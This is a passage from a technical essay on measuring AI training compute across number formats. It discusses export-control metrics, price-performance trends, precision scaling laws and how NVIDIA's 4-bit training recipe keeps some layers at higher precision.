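capacity per dollar = sum of (TPP × units sold) ÷ sum of (price × units sold).

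Chips that took a larger share of spending had more influence on the estimate of capacity per dollar. In constant 2025 dollars, capacity per dollar rose from about 5.6 × 10¹¹ to 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second. A fitted exponential trend gives growth of 49% a year (90% confidence interval: 36% to 66%), or a doubling time of 1.7 years. Capacity per dollar grew about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300.

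TPP suits this purpose because the 24 chips have no single best format in common. But the study needs one TPP for the GB300, and its published scores make it possible to work out which. Setting an H100 at its 2025 price of $26,000 equal to 1, Epoch AI gives the GB200 a score of 1.76 and the GB300 a score of 2.33 in the last quarter of 2025. You and colleagues put the price of a GB300 at $38,000 to $49,000, and the geometric mean of that range is about $43,000. The implied TPP is

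2.33 × 15,800 × 43,000 ÷ 26,000 ≈ 61,000.

This matches 60,000, the value with FP4, and is far from 40,000. The same calculation for the GB200, at a price of about $37,000, gives the expected 40,000. Epoch AI's price-performance study therefore includes the GB300's extra FP4 speed, while its chip sales figures exclude it.

Without FP4, the GB300's score would fall by a third to about 1.55. It would then offer about 12% less capacity per dollar than the GB200, instead of 32% more. GB300s made up more than half of the spending in the last quarter of 2025, so the lower score would also slow the overall trend. Refitting the trend to Epoch AI's quarterly data with only that score changed gives growth of about 40% a year instead of 49%. The 40% figure is inside the published interval, but that interval comes from resampling the data and doesn't account for the choice of unit.

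You and colleagues think the GB300's higher price is mainly due to about 100 gigabytes of extra memory, which neither TPP nor an 8-bit unit accounts for. The lower score therefore doesn't show that buyers got a bad deal.

The choice of method matters more in comparisons between countries. The Institute for Progress estimated the US lead over China in AI computing capacity produced in 2026, assuming no US chips reached China. The United States would have 21 times as much capacity if Blackwell chips were counted at their FP8 speed and 49 times as much if they were counted at their FP4 speed. Chinese chips have no 4-bit mode, so switching to FP4 raises only the American total. The higher estimate treats an FP4 operation as equal to an FP8 one, which triples the rating of a B300, a chip of the same generation as the GB300. TPP would raise that rating by only half, putting the American lead between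 the two estimates.

### Bits and silicon

One objection to TPP is that the chip area an operation needs isn't proportional to its bit width. A simple circuit multiplies two mantissas by forming one small product for every pair of bits, so its size grows with the square of the mantissa's length. Counting the leading 1, a BF16 mantissa has 8 bits and needs 64 products, an E4M3 mantissa has 4 bits and needs 16, and an FP4 mantissa has 2 bits and needs 4. By that measure, an FP4 multiplication needs a sixteenth of the area of a BF16 one, and TPP's weight of a quarter is much too high.

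However, the multiplier is only part of the circuit. NVIDIA's chips add up the results in 32-bit precision regardless of the input format, so that part of the work doesn't shrink with the inputs. The wires and memory that carry the inputs shrink roughly in line with the number of bits. A weight of a quarter lies between these extremes, but nobody derived it from the area or energy that an operation uses. The GB300 also shows that a designer can add a lot of FP4 speed without a matching increase in anything else.

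The best reply is that TPP doesn't have to measure silicon, because an export rule most needs a measure that anyone can calculate from a datasheet and that applies equally to all makers. The Bureau of Industry and Security has a separate measure for silicon, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic dies in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 still falls under the strictest controls if its density is 5.92 or more, so a designer can't escape them by splitting a powerful chip into several small ones. The A100, with a TPP of about 5,000 and an area of 826 square millimetres, has a density of about 6.0, just over the limit.

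Regulators use performance density to measure how much capacity a maker gets from a given die area. It has the same problem with bit weights as TPP, because TPP is its numerator. A 50% rise in FP4 speed alone would raise the GB300's density by 50% if the die area stayed the same.

A reference format avoids the problem, since it needs no exchange rate between 4-bit and 8-bit operations. But it leaves out any speed gained from a new format, however useful that format becomes. The Institute for Progress's case for FP8 depended on how developers were training in late 2025. By November 2026 Thinking Machines Lab had published a method for training in 4 bits throughout, and if others follow, an 8-bit unit will increasingly understate what a GB300 can do. Analysts would then have to move to a 4-bit unit, but the H100 has no separate 4-bit speed. They could use its FP8 speed instead, but that would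 repeat the V100 problem with a newer pair of formats.

### Capacity and use

A more serious objection is that peak capacity in a format doesn't show whether anyone uses it. A company that trains in BF16 on GB300s uses a TPP of at most 40,000 per chip, yet each chip counts as 60,000 in Epoch AI's price-performance data. Even in FP4, training runs usually speed up by less than the ratio between the formats' peak speeds. Epoch AI acknowledges that real performance depends on software, memory and networking, and that its figures cover chips sold, some of which aren't yet running.

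This objection has little force for export controls. Officials have to decide before a sale, when they can't know which formats the buyer will use, and they care about what the chip could do. A high rating for an unused FP4 mode is therefore a sensible precaution. But memory speed also limits a chip, and it is usually the main limit when running finished models. The H200 is better at this than the H100 because its memory is faster, even though the two have the same TPP. The January 2026 rule therefore adds a second condition, that memory bandwidth be below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

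A similar but weaker argument applies to studies of spending. Buyers pay for the whole chip, including modes they may only use later, so peak capacity per dollar fairly describes what the market offers. It is a less reliable measure of how much more training a dollar buys. To measure that, I would use the 40% growth rate without the GB300's extra FP4 speed, at least for a period that ended in 2025, when few developers had the software to use it.

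Pilz and colleagues draw their main trend in 16-bit but also publish separate results for each precision, so readers can check whether a finding depends on the choice of precision. A database of GB300 clusters could do the same by listing peak performance in BF16, FP8 and FP4.

The replies don't apply to counts of operations performed. Suppose a developer trains NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, and for simplicity does every operation in FP4. An analyst could convert the total to BF16 using the chip's speed ratio. This would give 1.8 × 10²³ on GB200s, where FP4 is four times as fast as BF16, and 1.2 × 10²³ on GB300s, where it is six times as fast, although the model, the data and the arithmetic are the same. Weighting by bit width gives 1.8 × 10²³ on both chips, but it still cuts the total by three-quarters without any evidence that the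 model is worse.

The chip-based conversion measures how long the run would occupy the hardware at peak speed. This helps estimate cost, but chip-hours and the developer's spending measure cost more directly.

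## The case for weighting operations by their effect on the model

Converting by chip speed or bit width cuts the operation count of a 4-bit run by three-quarters or more, whether or not the model is any worse. The alternative is to discount FP4 operations only to the extent that they raise the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token of a text. The quantity to plot would then be loss-equivalent compute, the BF16 training compute that would reach the same loss as the low-precision run. If a 4-bit run of 10²⁴ FLOP ends with a loss that BF16 would reach with 6 × 10²³ FLOP, each of its operations has a weight of 0.6.

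Any precision scaling law implies a weight for operations in each number format. These laws are formulas that predict a model's loss from its size, its training data and the formats used. Researchers fit them to help developers choose a format, and the researchers discussed here don't propose them as a rule for counting operations in compute trends.

### Fewer bits as fewer parameters

Precision scaling laws extend an older law that ignores number formats. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced DeepMind's Chinchilla model, fitted the losses of more than 400 training runs with

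L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β.

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited parameters and data because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is due to its limited data. A, B, α and β are fitted constants.

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 small language models at precisions from 3 to 16 bits and found that reducing the number of bits acted much like removing parameters. They kept the Chinchilla law but replaced N with an effective number of parameters,

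N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P/c))³,

where P is the number of bits and c is a fitted constant for how sensitive the model is to rounding. The cube is there because the team rounded three things: the weights, the activations (the intermediate values passed between layers) and the values used by the attention mechanism. Each has its own constant in the full version. With the published constants, the effective share of parameters is 99% at 16 bits, 83% at 8 bits and 19% at 4 bits. In this set-up, a 4-bit model would need about five times as many parameters to match a full-precision one trained on the same data.

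For the cost of training, Kumar and colleagues assume that compute is proportional to the number of bits:

C = (6 ÷ 16) × N × D × P.

This is the 6ND count with each operation weighted by bit width, as in Total Processing Performance. Dividing this measure of the compute used by N_eff, which measures what the operations contribute, gives the bits used per effective parameter. The result is about 16 at 16 bits, 9.7 at 8 bits, 9.5 at 7 bits and 21 at 4 bits, so the most efficient precision is 7 or 8 bits. Since neither N nor D affects this ratio, the best precision is the same for any compute budget, provided the developer is free to choose the model's size. If the size is fixed in advance, the best precision rises slowly with the budget, because extra bits become the only way to get more effective parameters.

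The estimate for 4 bits is probably much too pessimistic for current methods. Kumar and colleagues rounded only the forward pass, mostly to integers, and used one scale for a whole tensor of activations, whereas NVFP4 has a scale for every 16 numbers. They fitted the law to models of at most 220 million parameters. In a check with floating-point formats and models of up to 1.6 billion parameters, the optimum was also near 7 or 8 bits, but the integer-based predictions became less accurate at 4 bits. The team emphasizes the form of the law more than its constants, which it expects to vary with the architecture and dataset.

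### Separate weights for the forward and backward passes

Training in 4 bits saves most of its time in the backward pass, which takes about two-thirds of the compute. Castro, Panferov and colleagues (2025), in *Quartet*, a paper on training with MXFP4, therefore gave each pass its own term:

L = [A ÷ (N × eff_N)^α + B ÷ (D × eff_D)^β]^γ + E.

The parameter efficiency, eff_N, depends on the format of the forward pass. Rounding there limits what the model can compute, so it acts like having fewer parameters. The data efficiency, eff_D, depends on the format of the backward pass, where rounding makes the updates noisier and the model then needs more data to reach the same loss. Both efficiencies equal 1 at full precision. The exponent γ is another fitted constant, which lets the effects of size and data interact.

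Castro and colleagues fitted the law to models with 30 to 200 million parameters, trained on 25 to 800 tokens per parameter. For their own method, which does all the main matrix multiplications in MXFP4, they found an eff_N of 0.64 and an eff_D of 0.94. The run is then equivalent to a full-precision one with 64% of the parameters and 94% of the tokens, which would take

6 × 0.64N × 0.94D = 0.60 × 6ND.

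An MXFP4 operation would have a weight of 0.60 at any scale. To make up for the lower weight, MXFP4 has to be at least 1 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 1.7 times as fast as the baseline. Castro and colleagues measured training speedups of up to about 1.8 times over FP8 and 2.6 times over BF16, for single Transformer blocks on a consumer graphics card. They treat FP8 as lossless, so at those speeds MXFP4 would be slightly faster than FP8 and much faster than BF16 after weighting. They estimate that 4-bit training is the best choice for models with the size and data of Llama 3 or Qwen2.5. They extrapolated from far smaller models, although they also trained one 7-billion-parameter model to check that the method was stable.

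### Errors that more data and parameters don't remove

Both of these laws assume that a developer can always make up for rounding with a larger model or more data. Kim, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining*, dispute this. Their law, published in October 2026, adds two terms that depend only on the number format:

L = [A ÷ (ρ_N × N)^α + B ÷ (ρ_D × D)^β]^γ + ε_f + ε_b + E.

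Here ρ_N and ρ_D play the same roles as eff_N and eff_D. The new terms, ε_f and ε_b, are errors from rounding in the forward and backward passes, and neither shrinks as N or D grows.

Kim and colleagues illustrate the forward error with a single weight. Its ideal value is 0.25, but the forward pass must round it to a whole number, and the best one available is 0. During training, the unrounded weight keeps crossing the rounding boundary at 0.5, so the rounded weight keeps cycling through 1, 0, 0, 0. Its average loss stays above the best achievable loss however long training continues. The backward error arises when rounding biases the gradients, because the bias doesn't cancel out over more steps.

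The team tested the law on 375 runs of models based on Alibaba's Qwen3 architecture, with 280 to 910 million parameters and 12.8 to 35.8 billion tokens. The runs covered every combination of three formats for the forward pass and five for the backward pass. A separate comparison used a 430-million-parameter model trained on 12.8 billion tokens, with these increases in loss over BF16:

| Passes in NVFP4 | Increase in loss |
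|---|---|
| Backward only | 0.32–0.72% |
| Forward only | 0.94–1.22% |
| Both | 1.07–1.69% |

The ranges reflect different ways of scaling and rounding the numbers. Rounding in the forward pass harms the model more than rounding in the backward pass, even though the forward pass has half as many operations. A single weight for all NVFP4 operations would hide this difference.

In the fitted law, NVFP4 keeps 92% of the effective parameters and all of the effective data. Its persistent errors are 0.015 in the forward pass and 0.008 in the backward pass with the better rounding methods. For MXFP8, the two errors add up to about 0.0025. Kim and colleagues tested the law on runs with larger models or more data that they had left out of the fit. Its mean squared error was 1.6 to 11 times lower than the Quartet law's. Dropping the forward error from the law roughly tripled the prediction error, which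 is strong evidence for including it. The evidence for the backward error is weaker, because dropping it improved the predictions in two of the four tests.

To find the best format for a given budget, Kim and colleagues also need a measure of cost. They express it in BF16-equivalent FLOP:

C = 2ND × [(1 − p_f) ÷ λ₈ + p_f ÷ λ₄] + 4ND × [(1 − p_b) ÷ λ₈ + p_b ÷ λ₄].

The first part is for the forward pass and the second for the backward pass. p_f and p_b are the shares of the model's layers that use NVFP4 in each pass, with MXFP8 in the rest. λ₈ and λ₄ are the speeds of MXFP8 and NVFP4 training relative to BF16, which the team assumes to be the same in both passes. If MXFP8 is 1.8 times as fast as BF16 and NVFP4 is three times as fast, a run comes to 3.3ND entirely in MXFP8 and 2ND entirely in NVFP4, compared with 6ND in BF16. With MXFP8 in the forward pass and NVFP4 in the backward pass, it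 comes to 2.4ND.

BF16-equivalent FLOP measures chip time without accounting for the quality of the model. NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter run of 7.2 × 10²³ operations would count as 2.4 × 10²³ BF16-equivalent FLOP if all of it were in NVFP4 at three times the speed of BF16. Its loss-equivalent compute would be higher than that unless the lower precision had made the operations at least two-thirds less effective at reducing loss.

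Kim and colleagues combine the loss and cost formulas and predict that the best precision rises with the compute budget. At the speeds above, NVFP4 is best in both passes for small runs. MXFP8 becomes better for the forward pass at about 10²⁰ BF16-equivalent FLOP, and for both passes at about 5 × 10²². As a run grows, the losses from limited model size and data shrink while the persistent errors stay the same, so avoiding those errors eventually reduces the loss more than the extra speed does. If MXFP8 is only 1.4 or 1.6 times as fast as BF16, the switch happens at larger budgets, but the best precision still rises with the budget.

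This contradicts Kumar and colleagues' finding that the best precision is independent of the budget. The first switch point falls within the range of Kim and colleagues' experiments, whose largest run took about 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The second is at about 300 times that compute, so its location depends heavily on the persistent errors being constant.

### Converting a loss gap into compute

Developers who compare a low-precision run with a higher-precision one usually report the loss gap in per cent. The Chinchilla law can convert that gap into compute. If a developer divides the compute C between parameters and data in the best way, the size and data terms both shrink in proportion to the same power of C. The law then simplifies to

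L − E = K × C^(−s), where s = αβ ÷ (α + β)

and K is a constant. Suppose a BF16 run reaches loss L, and a low-precision run with the same N and D ends with a loss higher by a fraction g. The BF16 compute that would give the higher loss, divided by the actual number of operations, is

weight = [1 + g × L ÷ (L − E)]^(−1/s).

The 2022 Chinchilla coefficients are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, so s is 0.154 and 1/s is 6.5. For a run of 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the best split is about 99 billion parameters and 11.7 trillion tokens. The size term is 0.074 and the data term is 0.090, so the reducible loss, L − E, is 0.164 and the total loss is 1.854.

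A gap of 1% adds 0.0185 to a loss of 1.854. That increase is 11.3% of the reducible loss, the only part that more compute can lower. The weight is 1.113^(−6.5) ≈ 0.50, so the low-precision run counts as about half its operations. A gap of 0.3% adds 0.0056, or 3.4% of the reducible loss, and gives a weight of 1.034^(−6.5) ≈ 0.80, a loss of about a fifth of the compute.

These weights are sensitive to the irreducible loss, which no one can observe directly. If E were 1.74 instead of 1.69, with the total loss and the exponent unchanged, a 1% gap would cost 62% of the compute instead of half. That is a change of only 3% in E. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a published figure and found that the 2022 coefficients fitted them poorly. The original team's fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding the published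 coefficients made matters worse. Their corrected fit puts E at 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the same formula to results on C4, a public dataset of web text, and its coefficients give an E of 1.87. At 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP the three fits imply:

| Coefficients | Irreducible loss E | Reducible loss | Weight at a 0.3% gap | Weight at a 1% gap |
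|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla (2022) | 1.69 | 0.164 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 0.101 | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 1.87 | 0.100 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

The corrected coefficients are the better choice, so the 2022 ones probably understate the compute needed to close a loss gap. The formula also assumes the best split between parameters and data. Many developers train smaller models on more data than that split calls for. Further data then lowers the loss more slowly, so closing the same gap tends to take even more compute.

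A given percentage gap in loss is also equivalent to a larger percentage cut in compute when the run is larger, because less reducible loss remains. With the 2022 coefficients, a 1% gap is equivalent to cutting compute by about 21% at 10²¹ FLOP, by half at 7 × 10²⁴ and by 61% at 7 × 10²⁵. An analyst therefore can't measure a percentage gap in a small experiment and apply the resulting weight to a frontier model.

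### The speedup a format needs to break even

A faster format lets a developer do more operations in the same time on the same chips. It pays off if the additional operations make up for the lower weight of each one, so

break-even speedup = 1 ÷ weight.

At 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a format with a 0.3% gap has to be 1.24 times as fast as BF16 to break even according to the 2022 coefficients, or 1.37 times according to the corrected ones. With a 1% gap, the break-even speedup is 2.0 or 2.7. The fourfold and sixfold peak ratios of the GB200 and GB300 exceed these speedups, though training runs achieve less than the peak.

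The formula slightly overstates the benefit of the low-precision format, because a run that uses the extra speed is larger and so has a lower weight. If FP4 doubled the speed of the hypothetical 30-day run on 3,000 GB300s, the run would perform 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations instead of 7.8 × 10²⁴. With a 1% gap, the weight at that size is 0.46 under the 2022 coefficients, and the loss-equivalent compute is 7.2 × 10²⁴. The model would be slightly worse than one trained in BF16, despite using twice as many operations.

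For a developer who already trains in 8 bits, a 4-bit format should be compared with 8-bit training rather than with BF16. If MXFP8 is 1.8 times as fast as BF16 and has a negligible loss gap, a 4-bit format with a weight of 0.5 has to be 3.6 times as fast as BF16 to be worth using. This is why Kim and colleagues find MXFP8 better for large runs even when NVFP4 is three times as fast as BF16.

### Why the weights would need constant revision

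Loss-equivalent compute comes closest to what someone interested in capabilities wants to know. It also avoids the inconsistency in how the Frontier Model Forum treats recomputation and low-precision operations. However, it has serious problems as the basis for a long-running series.

The weight describes a training method more than a number format. Castro and colleagues applied their law to the integer version of LUQ, an earlier 4-bit method, and found an eff_N of 0.50 and an eff_D of 0.15. Their product is a weight of 0.075, about an eighth of the 0.60 for Castro and colleagues' own method, which also uses 4-bit numbers. *QuEST* (2025), a paper on training with very few bits, reports that better rounding lowers the best precision to about 4 bits, from the 7 or 8 that Kumar and colleagues found. Each such improvement would change the weight of new runs, so a table of weights by format would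 soon be out of date.

Even a full breakdown of operations by format wouldn't be enough to set the weight, because the effect on the model also depends on which layers use each format. Kim and colleagues trained models with half of the layers in MXFP8 and half in NVFP4 during the backward pass. Keeping the first and last layers in MXFP8 left 33% of the loss gap between the two formats, while keeping the middle layers in MXFP8 left 71%. Both runs did the same number of operations in each format. Few developers publish enough detail for an outsider to tell such runs apart.

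The best evidence for a particular run would be a BF16 run with the same model and data. Developers can afford that comparison for small models, but for a frontier model it would mean paying for the training twice. Analysts would have to extrapolate from small runs, and the Chinchilla law isn't very reliable for this. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the law to small runs and tested it on larger ones, with up to 50 times as much compute as any run in the fit. Its predictions got worse as the gap widened. *Skaling* (2026) found that a law with an extra exponent linking the size and data terms, like the γ in the Quartet law, generally extrapolates better. On one full set of runs, that law's prediction error for larger models was about two-thirds lower.

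The Chinchilla law is more reliable for dividing compute between parameters and data than for setting precision weights. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the best ratio of tokens to parameters stays nearly constant if α and β are about equal, and Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected fit gives a ratio of around 20, in line with the original team's other methods. But a precision weight depends on the predicted loss, and especially on E, which Castro and colleagues put at 1.35 for their models and Kim and colleagues put at 1.65 and 1.76 using two subsets of the same published experiments. Kim and colleagues' law also gives the MXFP4 forward pass an effective parameter share of 0.77 or 0.80, compared with Castro and colleagues' 0.64, because it attributes part of the damage to persistent error.

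If operations are weighted by how much they lower loss, there is also no obvious reason to adjust only for number format. Operations on better data or with a better optimiser should count for more too. Magic's roughly 50-fold saving over DeepSeek's model would then appear as roughly 50 times more compute per operation. Such a series would measure overall progress in training methods, which is useful but different from training compute.

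The most basic problem is that a fixed weight may not exist. Under the laws of Kumar and Castro and their colleagues, a given method has the same weight at every scale, and the percentage gap shrinks as runs grow. With the 2022 Chinchilla coefficients, a constant weight of 0.60 implies a gap of 2.2% at 10²¹ FLOP but only 0.7% at 7 × 10²⁴. Under Kim and colleagues' law, the gap for NVFP4 in both passes levels off at about 0.9%, and the weight keeps falling. Their fitted constants imply the following weights for runs with the best split between parameters and data:

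| Operations in the run | Weight of an NVFP4 operation |
|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 0.78 |
| 10²² | 0.56 |
| 10²⁴ | 0.24 |
| 10²⁵ | 0.11 |

Taken literally, the law also implies that a run entirely in NVFP4 could never match a BF16 run of more than about 2 to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, however many operations it used, because the loss from its persistent errors alone would exceed the BF16 run's whole reducible loss.

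The lower rows of the table are not reliable forecasts, because 10²⁵ FLOP is about 60,000 times the compute of the largest run in the study. Within the range Kim and colleagues tested, their law and the Quartet law are similarly accurate, with average errors of about 0.06% and 0.1% on the Qwen3 models. The two laws give very different weights only at scales where neither team has data. Loss gaps measured in much larger runs can help decide between them. A gap that stays near 1% as runs grow would favour Kim and colleagues' law, and one that keeps shrinking would favour a constant weight.

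## How 4-bit training works and which operations stay at higher precision

When developers say they trained a model "in FP4", they usually mean that most of the matrix multiplications in its linear layers used 4-bit inputs. Linear layers multiply their inputs by learned weights and do most of the arithmetic in a large language model. Some linear layers and the other operations run in BF16 or FP32, so a discount for 4-bit operations, whether based on bit width or on a loss gap, should apply to only part of a training run.

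### One linear layer

Suppose a linear layer has weights W and receives inputs X from the layer before it. Training requires three matrix multiplications:

- Forward pass: Y = X × Wᵀ gives the layer's output.
- Input gradient: dX = dY × W gives the gradient that the layer before it needs.
- Weight gradient: dW = dYᵀ × X gives the direction in which to adjust the layer's own weights.

Here dY is the gradient that arrives from the next layer, and ᵀ means the matrix's rows and columns are swapped. Each multiplication takes 2 FLOP per weight per token, so the three together give the 6 in the 6ND rule. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* describes NVIDIA's method, in which the chip rounds both inputs to NVFP4 before each multiplication.

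The chip adds up the products in 32-bit precision (FP32) because each number in the output is the sum of thousands of them, and in a shorter format a small product would be lost to rounding when added to a large running total. In *UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining*, Hu, Luschi and Balanca (2026) sent test inputs through NVIDIA's FP4 circuits to find out how they add. The outputs fitted a model in which the chip adds products in groups of 64, rounds each group's total to FP32 and then adds the totals in FP32.

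The optimizer, which updates the weights, also keeps an FP32 "master" copy of them. A single update is far too small to move a weight from one FP4 value to the next. A weight stored as 2 would have to grow by 25% before it rounded to 3, while one update typically changes it by well under 1%. In the FP32 copy, small updates add up until the FP4 version changes. NVIDIA also uses FP32 for the optimizer's running averages and for adding up gradients over a batch.

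These FP32 numbers take up a lot of memory but need little arithmetic. The widely used Adam optimizer does roughly a dozen operations per weight at each step. The three matrix multiplications do about 38 million per weight in the same step, with the 6.3-million-token batches that NVIDIA used for a 1.2-billion-parameter test model. In *Full-Stack FP4*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) stored Adam's running averages in NVFP4 as well, which saves memory but barely changes the share of operations done in 4 bits.

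### How an outlier erases its neighbours

Take a block of 16 activations in which the largest, 1.20, is also the largest in the whole tensor. The block's NVFP4 scale is then 1.20 ÷ 6 = 0.2. (The chip stores this scale as 448, the largest E4M3 value, and the tensor-wide scale converts it back to 0.2.) Rounding changes the block as follows:

| Original | Divided by 0.2 | Rounded to FP4 | Value after rescaling |
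|---|---|---|---|
| 1.20 | 6 | 6 | 1.20 |
| 0.30 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.30 |
| −0.18 | −0.9 | −1 | −0.20 |
| 0.12 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| −0.07 | −0.35 | −0.5 | −0.10 |
| 0.06 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 0.045, −0.04, 0.03, 0.03, −0.02, 0.02, 0.01, −0.01, 0.005 | between −0.2 and 0.225 | 0 | 0 |

Nine of the 16 numbers become zero, because anything smaller than 0.05 is closer to 0 than to the smallest FP4 step. If the outlier were in another block and 0.02 took its place, the scale would be 0.30 ÷ 6 = 0.05, and only 0.01, −0.01 and 0.005 would become zero.

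The same thing happens in large runs. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA's report on a 120-billion-parameter model, describes how the number of weight gradients that were exactly zero grew during training to 7% of all parameters. In a comparison on a smaller model, NVFP4 produced about three times as many zeros as BF16 over a trillion tokens, and the number returned to normal when NVIDIA switched to BF16.

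### Random error and bias

Rounding errors do the most damage when they are repeatedly in the same direction. Suppose a scaled gradient is 0.1 for 1,000 steps in a row. Rounding to the nearest FP4 value gives 0 every time, so the total is 0 instead of 100. Stochastic rounding picks one of the two neighbouring values at random, with the nearer one more likely. Here it gives 0.5 with a probability of 20% and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.1. After 1,000 steps the total is about 100, give or take 6. Each result is less accurate, but the errors mostly cancel. This matters for gradients because, as *Quartet II* (2026) explains, a consistent bias can keep pushing the weights in the wrong direction.

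The uneven spacing of FP4 values also biases rounding toward zero. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Shrinkage Bias in LLM FP4 Pretraining*, point out that every number from 1.75 to 2.5 rounds to 2. If the numbers are spread evenly over that interval, their average is 2.125, so rounding shrinks them by 0.125 on average. The same happens around 4, with twice the error. When the output of one multiplication feeds into the next, the shrinkage compounds. Shrinkage of 0.2% in each of 100 successive multiplications would remove 18% of the signal, whereas independent random errors of 0.2% would typically add up to about 2%. Zhao and colleagues got a smaller loss gap with evenly spaced 4-bit values, including on a 124-billion-parameter model, but current FP4 hardware is designed for the unevenly spaced E2M1 values.

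Random error doesn't always average out well. *Normalized Architectures are Natively 4-Bit* (2026) reports measurements of rounding error in a 3.6-billion-parameter model whose multiplications each sum 4,096 products. The error was about 15% of the size of a typical product. In a standard Transformer, it was still about 12% of the result after summation, because the products have mixed signs and partly cancel. In a normalized Transformer, which holds its weights and activations to a fixed length, the products reinforced one another slightly and the error fell to about 5%.

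### NVIDIA's recipe and what happens without each part

NVIDIA's recipe combines four techniques. To test them, NVIDIA took its 12-billion-parameter model after 3.43 trillion tokens of NVFP4 training and continued training several copies, each with one technique removed or reduced. It also ran tests on the 1.2-billion-parameter model.

**Two-dimensional weight scaling** gives the forward and backward passes the same rounded weights. A block has to lie along the direction in which the chip sums the products, and that direction differs between the two passes. With ordinary blocks of 16 numbers in a row, a weight would belong to different blocks in the two passes and could round to two different values, so the gradients would be those of a slightly different model. NVIDIA therefore uses one scale for each 16 × 16 square of weights. Loss in the 12-billion-parameter model got worse without this,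 even though the squares are coarser than the rows. However, NVIDIA traced many of the zero gradients to this coarser scaling, in squares that contained both large and small weights.

**Random Hadamard transforms** spread outliers over a whole block. NVIDIA first flips the signs of some numbers at random, then theransform replaces each 16 numbers with 16 of their sums and differences, each divided by 4. If both inputs of a multiplication are transformed, the transforms cancel and the result is unchanged apart from rounding. In the example block, the outlier of 1.20 would contribute 0.30 or −0.30 to each of the 16 new numbers. The other 15 numbers would add or subtract at most 0.26, so all 16 new numbers would be between 0.04 and 0.56 in size and none would round to zero.

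NVIDIA transforms only the inputs to the weight-gradient multiplication. Removing the transforms raised the loss of the 12-billion-parameter model, but adding them to either of the other two multiplications made the 1.2-billion-parameter model worse. The transforms add about 0.3% more arithmetic for a layer with 2,048 inputs and 6,144 outputs, but they increase the running time by a larger percentage because they also move data through memory.

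**Stochastic rounding** applies only to gradients. The 12-billion-parameter model needed it in both backward multiplications to converge properly. When NVIDIA also applied it to the weights or activations of the smaller model, training diverged, probably because stochastic rounding makes larger individual errors than rounding to the nearest value. *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* (2026) reports that stochastic rounding of gradients helped with MXFP4 but did more harm than good with HiFloat4, a finer 4-bit format.

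**Keeping selected layers in higher precision** matters most for stability. The smaller model diverged early in training when every linear layer used plain NVFP4. Keeping the last four blocks in BF16 prevented this, but keeping the first four in BF16 did not. NVIDIA kept the first two and last eight of the 12-billion-parameter model's 62 blocks in BF16, or 16% of the linear layers. This was more than necessary, since training stayed stable with only the last four blocks in BF16.

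The random sign flips and the size of the Hadamard transform made no noticeable difference to the smaller model but did affect the larger one, so the smaller model would have been a poor guide to these two choices.

### Do some layers have to stay in BF16?

Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) compared recipes on longer runs in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, a workshop paper at the ICML machine-learning conference. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model and a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters (3 billion active) on up to a trillion tokens. They also built an improved recipe, Mosaic, which removes bias from the gradients with less noise and chooses better block scales.

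Even with Mosaic, the 8-billion-parameter model diverged after about 300 billion tokens when all its linear layers were in NVFP4. With the last 15% of the network in BF16, it reached a trillion tokens with a loss gap of just under 1.2%. The mixture-of-experts model, also with its last 15% in BF16, finished with a gap of just under 0.81%. With all its layers in NVFP4, the gap kept growing throughout training, whichever technique the team used in the backward pass. Agrusa and colleagues conclude that better rounding can't replace the high-precision layers.

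Compared with NVIDIA's original recipe, Mosaic reduced the loss gap by 0.24 percentage points on the first model and 0.36 on the second. Repeated runs differed by about 0.03% and 0.06% in training loss, so these gains are unlikely to be noise. Mosaic also replaces two-dimensional scaling with scaling in rows of 16, and rounds the already rounded weights again for the backward pass. This suggests that the forward and backward passes need similar but not necessarily identical weights. The ranking of the recipes didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens, so short tests can easily favour the wrong one.

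Hu and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter architecture with all 112 internal linear layers in FP4, using block scales with a wider range than NVFP4's. Current chips don't support these wider scales, so the team simulated them in software. Training was stable, but it stopped at 189 billion tokens, well before the point where Agrusa and colleagues' run diverged. A run in ordinary NVFP4 with no exempt layers or Hadamard transforms had repeated loss spikes.

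Fishman, Sun and colleagues (2026) give a stronger counterexample in *Dory1.0-4B*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 4.5 trillion tokens in NVFP4 without keeping the first or last layers at higher precision. Their model is a normalized Transformer, the design in which rounding error averages out better. High-precision layers therefore seem necessary for standard architectures in NVFP4, but 4-bit training doesn't always require them.

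Keeping a few layers in BF16 can also add little training time. In Hu's tests on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, leaving the last four blocks in BF16 cut the loss gap from 1.34% to 0.87% and slowed training by 2%. Developers therefore have little reason to use 4 bits everywhere, and runs that mix precisions are likely to remain common.

### Finding the share of operations in each format

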